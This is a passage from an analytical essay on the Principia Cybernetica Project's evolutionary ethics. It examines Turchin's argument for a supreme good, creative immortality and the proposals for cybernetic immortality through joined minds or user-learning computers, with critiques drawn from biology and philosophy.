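# Cybernetic immortality and evolutionary ethics in the Principia Cybernetica Project

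## The Principia Cybernetica Project and the ideas behind its ethics

The Principia Cybernetica Project was an attempt, begun in 1989, to build a complete philosophy out of cybernetics and the theory of evolution. Cybernetics is the general study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Its founders were Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist whom the Soviet Union had expelled, and Cliff Joslyn, a systems theorist and software engineer. Francis Heylighen, a physicist and cognitive scientist at the Free University of Brussels, joined them in 1990. Like older philosophical systems, theirs had a theory of what exists, a theory of knowledge and an ethics. They based the ethics on the value of survival, in an evolutionary sense, and proposed a supreme goal they called cybernetic immortality, in which human minds would outlast their bodies by moving into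 other material. Turchin told Koen Van Damme in a 1996 interview on the project's website, Principia Cybernetica Web, that the ethics was perhaps the most important part of the project.

### The people and the project

Turchin (1931–2010) came to philosophy from physics. He studied neutrons and solids, then moved in 1964 to the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow and wrote the programming language Refal. In 1990, Joslyn described Refal in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin* as the Soviet Union's preferred language for artificial intelligence. Turchin's political trouble began in 1968, when he signed letters protesting the treatment of dissidents and circulated underground copies of *The Inertia of Fear*, his attack on the remnants of Stalinism. The historian of science Loren Graham describes what followed in his foreword to Turchin's *The Phenomenon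 of Science* (1977). Turchin defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov against the Soviet press in 1973, and his institute demoted him and then dismissed him in July 1974. He went on to chair the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. In 1977 the authorities forced him and his family to leave the country, and he settled in New York, where he taught computer science at City College from 1979 to 1999.

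Turchin compared society to a multicellular organism, but he warned in his 1977 book that a vulgar version of this comparison easily leads to the idea of a totalitarian state. He kept the comparison but also insisted on the freedom of the individual.

Turchin and Joslyn met in 1987. Turchin wanted a philosophical system with many authors, and Joslyn proposed building it through hypertext, electronic mail and electronic publishing. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, they began posting their first documents to a mailing list for systems researchers in the autumn of 1989. One of these, a manifesto, was deliberately strong in tone and led to a sometimes heated debate. Someone accused Turchin and Joslyn of being Stalinists. Joslyn told Van Damme that he could see how a reader might make that mistake on first meeting the idea of the world as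 one large hierarchy of control. Heylighen, who had independently been developing a very similar philosophy, answered the postings with detailed comments and became the third editor in the spring of 1990.

The name echoes *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell used mathematical methods to lay foundations for mathematics. The three editors likewise wanted to use cybernetic methods to lay foundations for cybernetics. Their text would consist of many short linked pages, to which people around the world could contribute. Variation and selection would act on the pages as they do on organisms. The website opened in July 1993 as the first web server in Belgium. Seven years later it held about 2,000 documents, according to *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View* (Heylighen, 2000), an insider's evidently proud review of the project's first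 decade.

Organising agreement was harder than organising pages. The editors first planned separate pages for consensus, disagreement and individual discussion. Later they wanted groups of any size to be able to mark out what they agreed on. Joslyn noticed that the vaguer a statement is, the more people will sign it, and admitted that such a system was harder to build than to describe. This matters when reading the ethics, because all three editors jointly signed some of its central pages, and a few sentences there fit poorly with those around them.

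Turchin died on 7 April 2010, and Heylighen's biographical page, *Francis Heylighen*, describes the project as "essentially dormant" since then. Joslyn went on to other work and is now a chief scientist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, according to Binghamton University's *Cliff Joslyn*. The three left the system unfinished. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Expandable Table of Contents*, dated July 2007, still marks the pages for "Control hierarchy", "Goal", "Highest values" and "Human Freedom" as empty, so the meaning of these terms has to be inferred from the surrounding pages.

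### Control, selection and new levels

The basic unit of the philosophy is the control system. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, by Turchin, Heylighen, Joslyn and their research assistant Johan Bollen, divides it into a controller and the thing it controls. The controller contains a representation of the controlled thing and, usually, a goal. It compares the representation with the goal, acts to reduce the difference, registers the result and compares again. This loop is called feedback. Turchin's 1977 book illustrates it with an imaginary water animal that "loves" a temperature of 16 degrees. The animal's nerves encode that temperature as a certain frequency of impulses, and it swims about until the surrounding water produces a frequency close to that one. A control system does not need to think, and its goal need not be a separate component, since it can be implicit in how the system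 works.

Control in this sense works in one direction. A controller may change the controlled system in any way, including destroying it, while the controlled system can affect the controller only by changing the controller's internal representation. Two systems can control each other, but the authors count that as two relations of control.

The theory does not depend on what a control system is made of. Heylighen writes that the same organisation could in principle exist as a network of neurons, transistors, molecules or people. Cybernetic immortality depends on this assumption, which he states as a premise of systems theory without arguing for it.

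A control hierarchy is an arrangement of systems in levels, each steering the one below it. In a computer, the hardware at the bottom level carries out arithmetic. A program determines which operations the hardware performs, a translator produces that program from what the user has written in a language such as Fortran, and the user is at the top. Goals form a similar hierarchy. Someone who wants to catch a train has to leave home by eight, and to leave by eight has to find the keys. The goals at the top, which a person holds for the sake of nothing further, are called supreme goals, or ultimate values. According to the project, an animal's supreme goals are inborn and consist of survival and reproduction, while human beings can set their own.

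The other half of the philosophy is evolution, which the authors apply far beyond biology. Things combine, by chance or otherwise, and the combinations that hold together or multiply quickly persist. Heylighen calls these combinations fit. He applies the idea to molecules, crystals, species, societies, theories and even the laws of physics. He grants that "fit systems survive" is a tautology, but considers this an advantage because a principle with no content of its own needs no deeper foundation. Knowledge is also part of the scheme, because it allows selection in advance. An animal that remembers which berries made it ill can reject them without eating them again, so its memory eliminates a bad choice that the environment would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal.

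Culture evolves by the same mechanism, with memes in place of genes. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture, such as an idea or a rule of conduct, that is copied from mind to mind. Memes exist in brains, books and computers. A gene outlives its carrier if the carrier has offspring, but most of what a person learns is never copied and disappears when the person dies. Joslyn and Turchin (1993) emphasized this difference and concluded from it that human death, which biological evolution had needed, serves no purpose in the evolution of culture.

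The metasystem transition is the concept that links control to evolution. Turchin uses the term for the joining of several systems under a new, higher level of control. *The Metasystem Transition*, by Turchin and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, defines it as the formation of a larger system S′ from a number of copies of a system S, possibly with variations, and a mechanism that controls how the copies behave and how more of them arise. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S. If A was the highest activity of the old system, the transition adds a new activity A′, which is the control of A. The standard example is the multicellular organism, where S is a cell that can live alone. Cells multiply and stay together, and at first the "control" is only their sticking to one another. In further transitions, cells specialise and form tissues and organs, and eventually hormones and a nervous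 system govern the whole.

The example also shows how broad the term "control" is, since it covers both adhesion between cells and government by a brain. *Control* concedes that its definition includes systems most writers would not describe that way. Graham, a sympathetic reader, had already remarked in 1977 that critics would ask whether Turchin's key terms could be clearly understood from the book. The question matters for the ethics because the authors treat metasystem transitions as the steps of evolutionary progress, and people tend to favour progress. A definition loose enough to cover any kind of joining together cannot by itself show that a particular joining is an improvement.

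### The texts, and a Russian precedent

The ethics is spread over several texts written over some thirty years. Turchin wrote the oldest, *The Phenomenon of Science*, in 1970. A Soviet publisher accepted it but dropped it when Turchin fell out of favour, and Columbia University Press published it in English in 1977. *The Phenomenon of Science* describes the history of life as a series of metasystem transitions. Control of position is movement, and control of movement is the simple reflex. The series continues through complex reflexes and learning by association to human thought, which is the control of associating. Culture, the highest level, is the control of thought.

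Turchin and Joslyn wrote the second text, *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which is on Principia Cybernetica Web and dated October 1989. It has 21 short numbered sections, and the claims about immortality take up about half of them. The journal *Kybernetes* later printed a version as *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part I)* (Turchin and Joslyn, 1990).

The website's ethics pages come next, and some of them are older than the website. Turchin (1991) discussed the afterlife that religions promise. In another page from the same month, Turchin (1991) considered endless bodily life and wrote that without some kind of development it seemed to him a nightmare. Turchin (1997) discussed creative immortality, or living on through one's work. All three editors signed the two central pages, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Will for immortality* and *Cybernetic Immortality*, in August 1993, and revised the second in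 March 1997. Heylighen's 2000 review is the last and most orderly of the main texts.

Another Russian, Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), had made the defeat of death a task for science before Turchin did. According to The Conversation's *Russian cosmism*, Fedorov, who founded the movement of that name, imagined within a Christian philosophy that humanity could use technical progress to revive its ancestors, become immortal and take charge of the cosmos. In the Manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn also expected science to overcome death and human nature to change in the process. They too tied immortality to space, writing that only "integrated immortal creatures" could conquer it.

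The differences are large, however. Tumarkina (2023), in *The Evolution of Death and Immortality Ideas from Russian Cosmism to Synergy*, explains that for Fedorov, morality requires the resurrection of all the dead. The Manifesto offers nothing to the dead, because Turchin and Joslyn wanted to preserve the organisation of living minds. They guessed that only a small part of humanity would accept the offer. They saw God as a pantheist does, as the highest level of control in the universe, with no promise of salvation.

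Turchin's ideas resemble Fedorov's, but the project's documents do not show that he drew on them, and any influence remains conjecture. Graham's foreword names eleven thinkers whose schemes of cosmic evolution resemble Turchin's, among them Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Alexander Bogdanov and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. Fedorov appears neither in that list nor in Turchin's preface. Vernadsky might be an indirect link, since Graham counts him among Turchin's sources and e-flux places him in the scientific branch of cosmism. But Turchin could have drawn on Vernadsky's ideas about the biosphere without taking anything from Fedorov's about death. Fedorov's absence from these texts does not prove that he had no influence, either. Tumarkina notes that Soviet philosophy had practically shut cosmism out, so an author with a manuscript for a Soviet publisher in 1970 would have had reason to omit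 Fedorov's name. The Manifesto names no forerunners.

### Free choice and fitness

The ethical texts have different starting points. Turchin stresses choice. In the Manifesto, he and Joslyn write that each individual sets the supreme goals of his or her life in "an act of free choice", and that this is why so many moral and religious teachings exist. They add that these teachings share the will to immortality, the refusal to accept one's own disappearance. In his review, Heylighen starts from natural selection, calls fitness "the essential value", and then looks for more concrete guidelines that follow from it.

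Heylighen and Turchin each appeal to both free choice and evolutionary fitness. Heylighen writes that nobody can derive values from facts about nature and that people are free to choose their goals. He cites Turchin for the point and reuses, almost word for word, a passage from *Will for immortality*. Turchin and Joslyn warn in the Manifesto that whatever fails to develop perishes, which sounds much more like selection than choice. The two ideas appear closest together on the jointly signed page. There the editors first caution that immortality is not an evolutionary necessity. Further down they call the will to immortality "not only desirable, but also evolutionarily demanded", and in the next sentence they say that no one can justify it as the ultimate goal, because people can only choose ultimate goals, not derive them.

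These statements may be compatible. Evolution may "demand" something only in the sense that those who refuse it will not last, which would leave them free to refuse. Heylighen reads it roughly this way. He writes that no law of nature forbids suicide, but that the world will go on without the person and soon forget them. On this reading, someone who knowingly puts another goal above survival has made no factual error. Any reason for that person to choose differently must come from somewhere other than natural selection, and Turchin looked for one in how people respond to knowing they will die.

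## Turchin's argument for a supreme good

Turchin's argument is in the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*. There Turchin claims for science the role of "supreme judge and master of the entire society", then asks whether it can fill that role, since people also need to know what is good. He does not number his steps. In order, and including one that he mostly takes for granted, they are:

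1. Science can show what exists, what will happen if someone acts in a certain way, and what a person must do in order to reach a given goal. It cannot show what anyone must do without an "in order that".
2. A person can deduce a goal only from another goal.
3. The supreme goal has no goal above it, so nobody can deduce it. Each person has to choose it freely.
4. The universe has a plan of evolution, which is the general growth of organisation and control. Ethical teachings that oppose this plan leave no lasting trace.
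5. People protest against death and want something of themselves to last.
6. No soul outlives the body, so people can last only through what they leave behind.
7. Someone who wills immortality will therefore choose to make a constructive contribution to the evolution of the universe.

Turchin calls such a contribution the Highest Good. He thinks most traditional values follow from it, though he does not derive them. He wants people to discard the rest as ruthlessly as they suppress animal instincts.

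Turchin illustrates the limits of science with a remark he credits to an American philosopher: studying the train schedules will not help you choose a train if you do not know where you are going. He also explains how people came to need a goal. An animal's good is whatever satisfies it. Culture changes what people find satisfying, so that a hunter's pride in his endurance can outweigh his discomfort. Later, people notice that their wants depend on their upbringing and that they can change them by reflection. They then ask what they ought to want, but find no fixed basis for an answer because they are also free to choose their desires about desires.

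Even if nobody can deduce the supreme goal, it does not follow that people choose it. They might be born with one, as animals are, and neither deduce nor choose it. Turchin therefore has to show that nature gives people no such goal.

### The attack on natural values

Turchin argues against what he calls the theory of natural values, which holds that people are born with a yearning for knowledge, beauty, justice and love of their neighbour, and find their highest satisfaction in fulfilling it. The theory also holds that they need no further doctrine about the meaning of life, and that invented doctrines may do harm by leading people to act immorally in the name of a Supreme Good.

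Turchin first objects on factual grounds that children who grew up among animals show no understanding of these higher values, so the developing brain does not produce them by itself. A supporter can answer that only a "general foundation" is inborn and that society has to bring it out. Turchin replies that this means nothing until someone describes the foundation. He proposes that it is the ability to control one's associations, or to connect ideas at will. This ability frees people from instinct but does not determine what they do instead, and a society can develop many different values from it.

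He also objects that the theory is conservative, because anyone who mistakes present ideals for human nature has no reason to improve them. He compares its supporters to a well-wisher who defends a peasant boy's dignity by claiming he is of noble birth, which gets the boy flogged when the lie is discovered.

The evidence from children is weaker than Turchin supposes. A child who grows up without human company does not learn to speak normally either, yet a capacity for language is part of human nature. The foundation can also be more definite than he allows. Curry's *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* follows David Hume in treating moral values as projections of natural desires for the common good of society, and argues that game theory, evolutionary biology and neuroscience explain why people have these desires. Conservatism is a fault only if development is good, which Turchin has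 not shown by this point in the chapter.

The attack also threatens his own conclusion. In two texts on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin calls the will to immortality an "inborn feature of human beings" (*Science and human values*, written in 1991) and immortality "the only natural supreme goal", because nobody invented it (a later dialogue with an imaginary questioner). But if an inborn yearning for justice cannot settle what people should live for, neither can an inborn yearning to live on. Turchin could consistently reply that he treats the will to immortality only as a motive, which each person is free to adopt or reject, but a supporter of natural values can say the same about justice.

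### Is there a plan of evolution?

Turchin did not mean the word "plan" to imply a planner. Graham's foreword to Turchin's book explains that evolution, as Turchin describes it, has no goals, only trial and error with a discernible pattern. Joslyn (1986), in *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, still complained about sentences such as "Nature's next task is to control movement", which he thought came close to deifying nature. He hoped that the translation and the popular style were to blame. When the questioner in the dialogue makes a similar complaint, Turchin concedes that he was speaking metaphorically.

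Turchin treats the plan of evolution as a law of nature. He points out that the most general laws, such as the conservation of energy, rule some things out but do not determine what will happen. The plan of evolution likewise "does not prescribe anything unequivocally", but it does exclude some things. In *Creative immortality*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, he adds that nobody has proved life to be inevitable, and that humankind could destroy itself and possibly all life.

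The comparison with physics causes a problem. Nobody can break the law of conservation of energy, so nobody needs a warning against trying. If the plan were a law of that kind, nobody could obstruct evolution, yet Turchin says that people can. The law must therefore be narrower, allowing people to act against the growth of organisation but not to leave anything lasting if they do. This is a claim about what survives, a subject biologists know a good deal about.

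The most complex organisms have certainly become more complex since life began. Il Bo Live, the University of Padua's magazine, reports good evidence that "vertical" complexity has increased, but says it is not known whether "horizontal" complexity, the number of different kinds of parts in an organism, has too. The vertical measure is close to what Turchin had in mind, since he counted levels of organisation. But the magazine distinguishes an increase in complexity from a tendency of evolution to produce one, and finds no proof of such a tendency.

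Such a result does not require a law of growth. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* points out that if life began in the simplest possible form, some later forms had to be more complex. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the process to a drunkard's walk. A drunkard who starts beside a wall and staggers at random will sometimes end up far from it, because the wall stops him on one side and nothing stops him on the other. The wall represents the minimum complexity that a living thing can have. The most complex forms move further and further from this minimum. According to *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution*, Gould thought that the average form nevertheless barely changes.

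Many lineages also become simpler. According to the same article, bacteria that become parasites inside other cells can lose up to 95 per cent of their genes and still keep the core functions of a cell. *Beyond the Second Law* estimates that for every complex multicellular organism, a dozen species have become simpler and live off it as parasites. These species have lost organisation but persist, which Turchin's law should rule out.

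Biologists disagree about how much of the old idea of evolutionary progress to keep. *Francisco J. Ayala* (2024) lists Darwin, Julian Huxley and Richard Dawkins among those who accept progress in evolution, and J. B. S. Haldane and Gould among those who deny it. In 1991 Daniel McShea argued that almost no empirical evidence supported a direction towards complexity, but according to *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* most biologists still believed in one.

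Researchers have also revived the search for a general law. Wong and colleagues proposed that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for some function, a law quoted in *Biological arrow of time* (2024). Critics told Quanta Magazine that nobody can test the theory. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, Lynch (2025) more harshly criticized papers by physicists, chemists and geologists that announce new laws of evolution. He wrote that they assume natural selection relentlessly pursues complexity, and that there is no evidence for this.

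A model in *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity* (2026) suggests a position between these two. In one mode of evolution, selection increases complexity because more complex bodies make fitter forms possible. In the other, changes barely affect fitness, and complexity rises on average because most of the available forms are complex. Selection can therefore favour complexity in some lineages without a law that applies to all of them.

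Turchin's plan also has a human stage, in which people join into societies and science becomes the highest level of control. In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed similar major transitions, with human society as the eighth and last. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that human society fails the usual test for such a transition, because formerly independent individuals have not merged into a larger individual. Heylighen similarly thought that social integration only restricts how people exchange thoughts and does not create a true metasystem. Turchin answers in the dialogue that society turns individuals' thoughts into systems of thinking and implants these in the next generation. This is a real form of control, but it does not show that further integration continues what cells did when they formed bodies.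 The philosopher Midgley objected to all such extrapolations towards superhuman beings, which she said rest on an "endless-escalator" model of evolution incompatible with Darwin's methods.

A modest version of the plan is consistent with this evidence. Organisation has grown in some lineages and in human culture, and people can decide to help it grow further. But they do not face extinction or oblivion merely because they decide otherwise, and that threat was supposed to connect the plan with ethics.

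### What destruction leaves behind

Turchin might still be right about human deeds. He reasons that each stage of evolution builds on the last, so a constructive act becomes part of everything that follows. He writes that acts against the plan "will be drowned in chaos and erased from the memory of the world".

However, destruction also determines what comes after it. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon in North America, and no future bird will descend from it. On a larger scale, *The evolution of universal adaptations of life is driven by universal properties* describes how mass extinctions repeatedly struck complex species, and complexity then accumulated again from the simple survivors. Bacteria survived all of these extinctions. If humans destroyed all life, as Turchin thinks they could, that would be their most lasting effect.

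Turchin's own chapter contains a counterexample. To show that individuals matter, he retells the rhyme in which a blacksmith has no nail, so a horse loses its shoe and goes lame, the commander dies, and the army flees. He concludes that small differences grow over time in a large, strongly interconnected system. This applies to the effects of negligence and malice as much as to those of invention.

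Turchin wants people to treat every situation as a crisis and to follow general principles that make good results more probable. He says that over many acts, the law of large numbers then guarantees a positive contribution. Yet a few pages earlier he refuses to apply that law to humanity, because it holds only for independent events and people influence one another. He gives no reason for thinking that a single person's acts are independent.

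Turchin could narrow his claim and say that a destroyer has effects but leaves no design for others to continue. This would explain why an empire can vanish while Greek geometry remains in use. But he also says that Aristotle's contribution will last forever, and physicists have abandoned most of Aristotle's physics, which lasts only through its effects on later thinkers. If effects are enough for Aristotle, they ought to be enough for a conqueror, or for Herostratus, who burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to become famous and whose name people still know.

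### Death as the source of ethics

After describing the plan, Turchin asks, "Really, why should I care about the plan of evolution?" He admits that seeing which teachings succeed is very different from deciding to follow one. Even if the plan were a proven law, a person could understand it perfectly and remain indifferent.

Turchin bases his argument on the will to immortality. Every rational being, he writes, knows that it will die and looks for a way out of this torment. He holds that this protest against death gives all ethical teachings their motive force. As evidence, the Principia Cybernetica Web page on the will to immortality describes the shock people usually feel in childhood when they first grasp that they will die, as if they were on death row. It cites Ecclesiastes to show that the feeling is ancient.

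Many people would recognise the will to immortality, but it does not follow that ethics comes from it. Epicurus's ethics, for example, treats it as something to cure. He taught that death is nothing to us, and that understanding this makes life enjoyable by removing the longing for immortality.

Buddhism is harder to reconcile with Turchin's account. In *Metaphysical immortality*, Turchin (1991) counts the migration of souls as one version of the immortality that religions promise, but Buddhists seek release from rebirth, and the Buddha's first sermon names craving for existence among the causes of suffering. Turchin also describes the will to immortality as a protest against "the disintegration of one's own personality", whereas Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self to preserve and try to give up their attachment to one. A defender of Turchin could fairly point out that early Buddhist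 texts call the goal "the deathless", so the teaching is still a response to death, but it does not aim to preserve the personality, as his account requires.

Moral rules also have explanations that don't involve death. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ethics*, by Heylighen and Turchin, explains "thou shalt not steal" by its advantages, since groups whose members depend on one another benefit from principles that promote cooperation and restrain selfishness. Someone who had never thought about dying would still have reason to want such a rule. The desires for the common good that Curry describes would also provide a motive.

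Turchin can give up the historical claim and keep most of his argument, since he needs only readers who want to last. But he could no longer suggest that his ethics carries on what all earlier teachings had in common. It would be one teaching among many, addressed to people who have that wish.

### Creative immortality

Turchin has to offer readers with that wish a kind of immortality they can believe in. Religions offer what he calls metaphysical immortality, the survival of the soul in another world or another body. He says this appeals to people because they protest against death, which makes them ready to accept a teaching that promises immortality from the start. The prospect of bliss or torment then gives them a reason to obey its rules. But he says that no physical reality corresponds to the idea of metaphysical immortality, and that under the influence of science it grows "increasingly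 abstract and pale".

In the 1977 book, Turchin says that "a very simple linguistic analysis" shows the immortal soul to be a meaningless concept, but he does not give the analysis. The later dialogue contains a criterion he could have used: a statement has meaning only if it leads, directly or in stages, to predictions that someone can check. A believer might answer that the doctrine predicts what he will experience after death.

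Turchin's replacement is creative immortality, the idea that mortal people survive their physical destruction by contributing to a universal and eternal process through their creative acts. He calls this process Evolution, though others may call it History or God. His examples are Aristotle and Newton. Few people read them now, but later knowledge depends on what they did. He also tells the story of Archimedes, who said that a Roman soldier could kill him but should not destroy his drawings. Turchin concedes that the story may be invented, but values it for showing that a creative person's work may become more important to them than life.

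The two kinds of immortality satisfy different wishes. A believer in the soul expects to go on thinking and feeling, whereas Archimedes would not have known whether his drawings survived. Turchin tries to close this gap by redefining the person. He says the soul is a form or organisation of matter, and that it makes little difference whether nerves, rock or letters carry it. He locates the essence of a personality in "unrepeatable, deeply individual creative acts" rather than in its stream of sensations, which would mean that a person's essence can outlast the body.

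His favourite examples do not fit this description well. Scientific discoveries are among the most repeatable creative acts. Leibniz, for example, worked out the calculus independently of Newton, and people can use it today without knowing anything about either man. In the dialogue, Turchin says that scientific models can be separated from the human mind but art cannot. By that standard, a poem should preserve more of its author than a theorem does, yet he says that science is the only human activity that shapes the future.

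The word "eternal" is also too strong. When the questioner objects that the universe may end, Turchin says he would be satisfied with a few billion years. Someone who accepts that limit does not, strictly speaking, want immortality, and another person might be equally content to be remembered by their grandchildren.

Turchin admits that creative immortality may seem "rather pale", a word he also applies to religious ideas, but insists that imaginative and creative people find it quite real. In 1977 he thought no other kind of immortality was possible, and wrote that people, like the apes they came from, "are not worth resurrection". By 1989 he and Joslyn were proposing cybernetic immortality as a fuller way to satisfy the wish for immortality.

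### People without the will to immortality

Turchin accepts that no knowledge or logic will force someone to accept the supreme values if that person "cannot or does not want to" will immortality. Such people, he writes, will live as slaves of circumstances and die without leaving a trace. He calls such a person a Philistine with a "wretched ideal" who fails to fulfil a human function, just as an animal without the instinct to reproduce fails to fulfil an animal one.

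These judgements do not follow from the argument. Turchin began by saying that people can learn from science only what to do in order to reach a goal. His conclusion has the same form, that people who want to last should make a constructive contribution. A person who does not want to last has not gone against this advice. Turchin also cannot appeal to a natural human function, because he insisted that nature gives human beings no goals.

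In the dialogue, Turchin's questioner takes this position, saying that mortal life suits him very well and will suit his children, and that evolution can proceed as it does. Turchin calls him a fundamentalist "in some sense" and his attitude unethical, because the questioner assumes that individuals make no difference to the future. The questioner replies that nobody can call anything unethical without first justifying an ethics. Turchin agrees. He says people can learn from his ethics only how they may hope to achieve immortality, and "if you do not want it, you can do whatever you please".

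A more common case is someone who wishes for immortality but does not put it first. In the 1977 book Turchin treats the will to immortality as the norm and its absence as an exception, but in the dialogue he says that it varies widely. A nurse who cares for dying patients, for example, may fear death and would be glad if something of hers lasted, yet she puts her patients' comfort above everything else, though little of her work will outlive them. Turchin could tell her that small acts sometimes have enormous consequences, but those are not why she does the work. His other answer is that a supreme goal must, by definition, take account of one's mortality, reach beyond death and relate the person to eternity. By that definition her patients' comfort is not a supreme goal, even if she would give up every other aim for it.

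## What cybernetic immortality means and why it was made a supreme goal

Cybernetic immortality would preserve a person's memories, self-consciousness and ability to go on making things, whereas creative immortality preserves what the person has made. Turchin and Joslyn define the idea in the Manifesto on Principia Cybernetica Web, where they describe a human being as "a certain form of organization of matter", which includes a control hierarchy with many levels. They associate the soul, or consciousness, with the highest level. In their view, this organisation can survive a partial, and perhaps a complete, change in the material that carries it. Cybernetic immortality is thus the survival of someone's mental organisation after other material has replaced their brain and body.

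The most important claim is the one qualified by "perhaps". Living bodies constantly replace their matter while keeping their form, so a partial change of material is ordinary. But the new matter is of the same kind and serves the same function. For a person to outlast the body altogether, their organisation would have to continue in something else, such as electronics. Turchin and Joslyn therefore need the project's general premise that organisation does not depend on its material.

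In Principia Cybernetica's *Epistemology*, the dialogue with an imaginary questioner, Turchin explains what he means by the survival of a form. The questioner objects that even genes are not immortal, because they decay with the body. Turchin replies that he means the genes' organisation. When a gene reproduces itself, people call the result the same gene, although it consists of different atoms. He thinks this also applies to the human soul, though whether a copy of a person would be the same person is a further question.

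### Living longer in the same body

In *Biological immortality*, Turchin (1991) grants that a self-renewing body could in principle live indefinitely if someone switched off its ageing mechanism, but he doubts that anyone could do so without rebuilding the whole machinery of bodily life. He also points out that accidents become a more serious threat the longer a person lives.

A rough calculation supports him on accidents. If they killed one person in 2,000 each year, someone who never aged would have a 61 per cent chance of living another 1,000 years, but less than a 1 per cent chance of living another 10,000. A stored mind could do better because its keepers could make copies, and Turchin says they would need some redundancy. If each copy ran the same yearly risk and the keepers replaced lost copies every year, three copies would give the mind an 88 per cent chance of lasting a billion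 years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or the keepers' bankruptcy could destroy all three at once.

The project's editors write that cybernetic immortality "subsumes" biological immortality, presumably because one way to preserve a mind's organisation is to keep it in its original body. Heylighen later took an interest in that possibility. In *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), he describes ageing as a loss of the ability to adapt to disturbances and looks for ways to restore it.

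### What changed between 1977 and 1989

At the end of his 1977 book, Turchin predicts that people's nervous systems will one day exchange information directly, under some higher system of control. He asks whether each person's consciousness would then remain as it is or merge with the others into "a single Supreme Soul". He considers a merger more probable and more attractive. The merged consciousness would be immortal in principle, as the human race is, and people would no longer die before seeing what became of their plans.

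He then asks whether that future consciousness might somehow be connected across time with the people of today, and so resurrect them. He sees no way to do this and no need for it in cosmic evolution. He keeps a little hope only because science understands so little about consciousness and the will.

By 1989, Turchin and Joslyn were writing that human immortality was "on the agenda of Cosmic Evolution". This conflicts with the earlier passage less than it seems to, because that passage concerns people who will be long dead, whereas the Manifesto concerns people who join a larger system while they are alive. But Turchin's view of what evolution requires did change. In 1977 he thought it did not require bringing any particular person back, and twelve years later he considered the loss of a human brain "an evolutionary absurdity". The main premise of the later argument was already in the 1977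 book, where he described the creative individual as the engine of evolution. He does not explain why he took so long to draw the conclusion. Computers may have influenced him, since he and Joslyn complain in the Manifesto that people still forget things although machines can store huge amounts of information and retrieve it in a split second.

In the dialogue, Turchin even allows for a kind of resurrection. Some organisations already store dead bodies in liquid nitrogen, and he thinks long-term memories might survive there for hundreds of years. He thinks that as long as the information remains, someone could start a new life that continues the old one. When the questioner objects that ice crystals damage the cells, Turchin asks whether he can prove that nobody will ever solve this problem. The reply is weak, since it could be used to defend almost any hope, and Turchin admits that it is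 a question of faith. He did not expect to have his own body frozen, because he thought it would cost too much.

### Joining nervous systems

Turchin and Joslyn's first proposal for achieving immortality was to connect people's nervous systems directly, creating "human super-beings". In Principia Cybernetica's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, the three editors extend the proposal to include computers. They explain that once brains and computers form one system, any biological part of it can die without killing the whole.

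In the dialogue, Turchin suggests that people would be born and grow up much as they do now. Later, probably when ageing became a problem, they would connect themselves to the super-being's brain, and as the body failed, the mind would become "only a part of the Supermind". He supports this with a law that biologists no longer accept, that each individual's development repeats the history of its species, but the scenario does not depend on it. He also expects joined minds to outcompete separate ones, because people exchange information very imperfectly through their eyes and ears.

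However, the survival of the whole does not by itself save any of its members. A human body outlives most of its cells, but those cells still die. For a person to survive, the larger system would have to take on that person's memories and ways of thinking before the brain failed, and the editors do not describe how. They also leave open whether the result would be one individual, which they call a "meta-being", or a society of individuals.

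### A computer that learns its user

In the other proposal on Principia Cybernetica Web, the editors imagine a computer that learns by association, as a brain does, and works continuously with one person. This does not require anyone to connect nerves or scan a brain. Eventually the computer can anticipate its user's "every reaction or desire". By then the two have in a sense merged, and it would be meaningless to separate them. If the user dies, the computer "might carry on as if nothing had happened". According to the editors, the person's mind could then be said to have survived in it.

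This proposal fits poorly with their definition. A computer that anticipates a person's reactions has a model of that person, and Turchin defines a model by its predictions. Let M be the procedure that turns a state of the world, W₁, into a representation, R₁. If an action a changes the world from W₁ to W₂, a good model has a procedure Fₐ for which

Fₐ(R₁) = M(W₂).

The equation requires the model's prediction from its first representation to match its representation of what actually happens, but it does not require the model to be organised like the thing it represents. An astronomer can predict an eclipse from tables that contain nothing resembling the Moon. Likewise, a computer could predict a person's reactions while working quite differently inside, and then the organisation that was supposed to survive would be gone. The editors could answer that a computer can predict a person well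 in entirely new situations only if it reproduces how that person thinks, which may be true, but they would have to show it.

Andrew Pickering, a historian of cybernetics, describes an older scheme of this kind in Metanexus' *H-: Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*. The British cyberneticians Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask wanted to train an adaptive system, such as a pond, to manage a factory. The manager would reinforce the moves he approved of until the system did the job well enough to be left in charge. Pickering suggests that this too is a kind of cybernetic immortality, since the manager's competence has passed into other material. But nobody would think that the manager had become conscious in the pond, and his family would probably want more than his competence preserved. How much of a person a trained system preserves depends on what one takes a person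 to be.

### Death as an evolutionary waste

Even if one of these proposals worked, Turchin and Joslyn would still need a reason for making immortality a goal of humanity. Their argument in the Manifesto has five steps:

1. In biological evolution, new forms come from mutations in genes, and nature tests the genes by the bodies they produce.
2. Nature has to destroy old bodies to make room for new ones, so multicellular organisms had to be mortal.
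3. In the evolution of culture, new forms come from human brains. The brain is now the source of creativity, "not an object of experimentation".
4. The source of creativity should last, as genes have lasted.
5. A person's death therefore destroys something that evolution needs, and evolution gains nothing from it.

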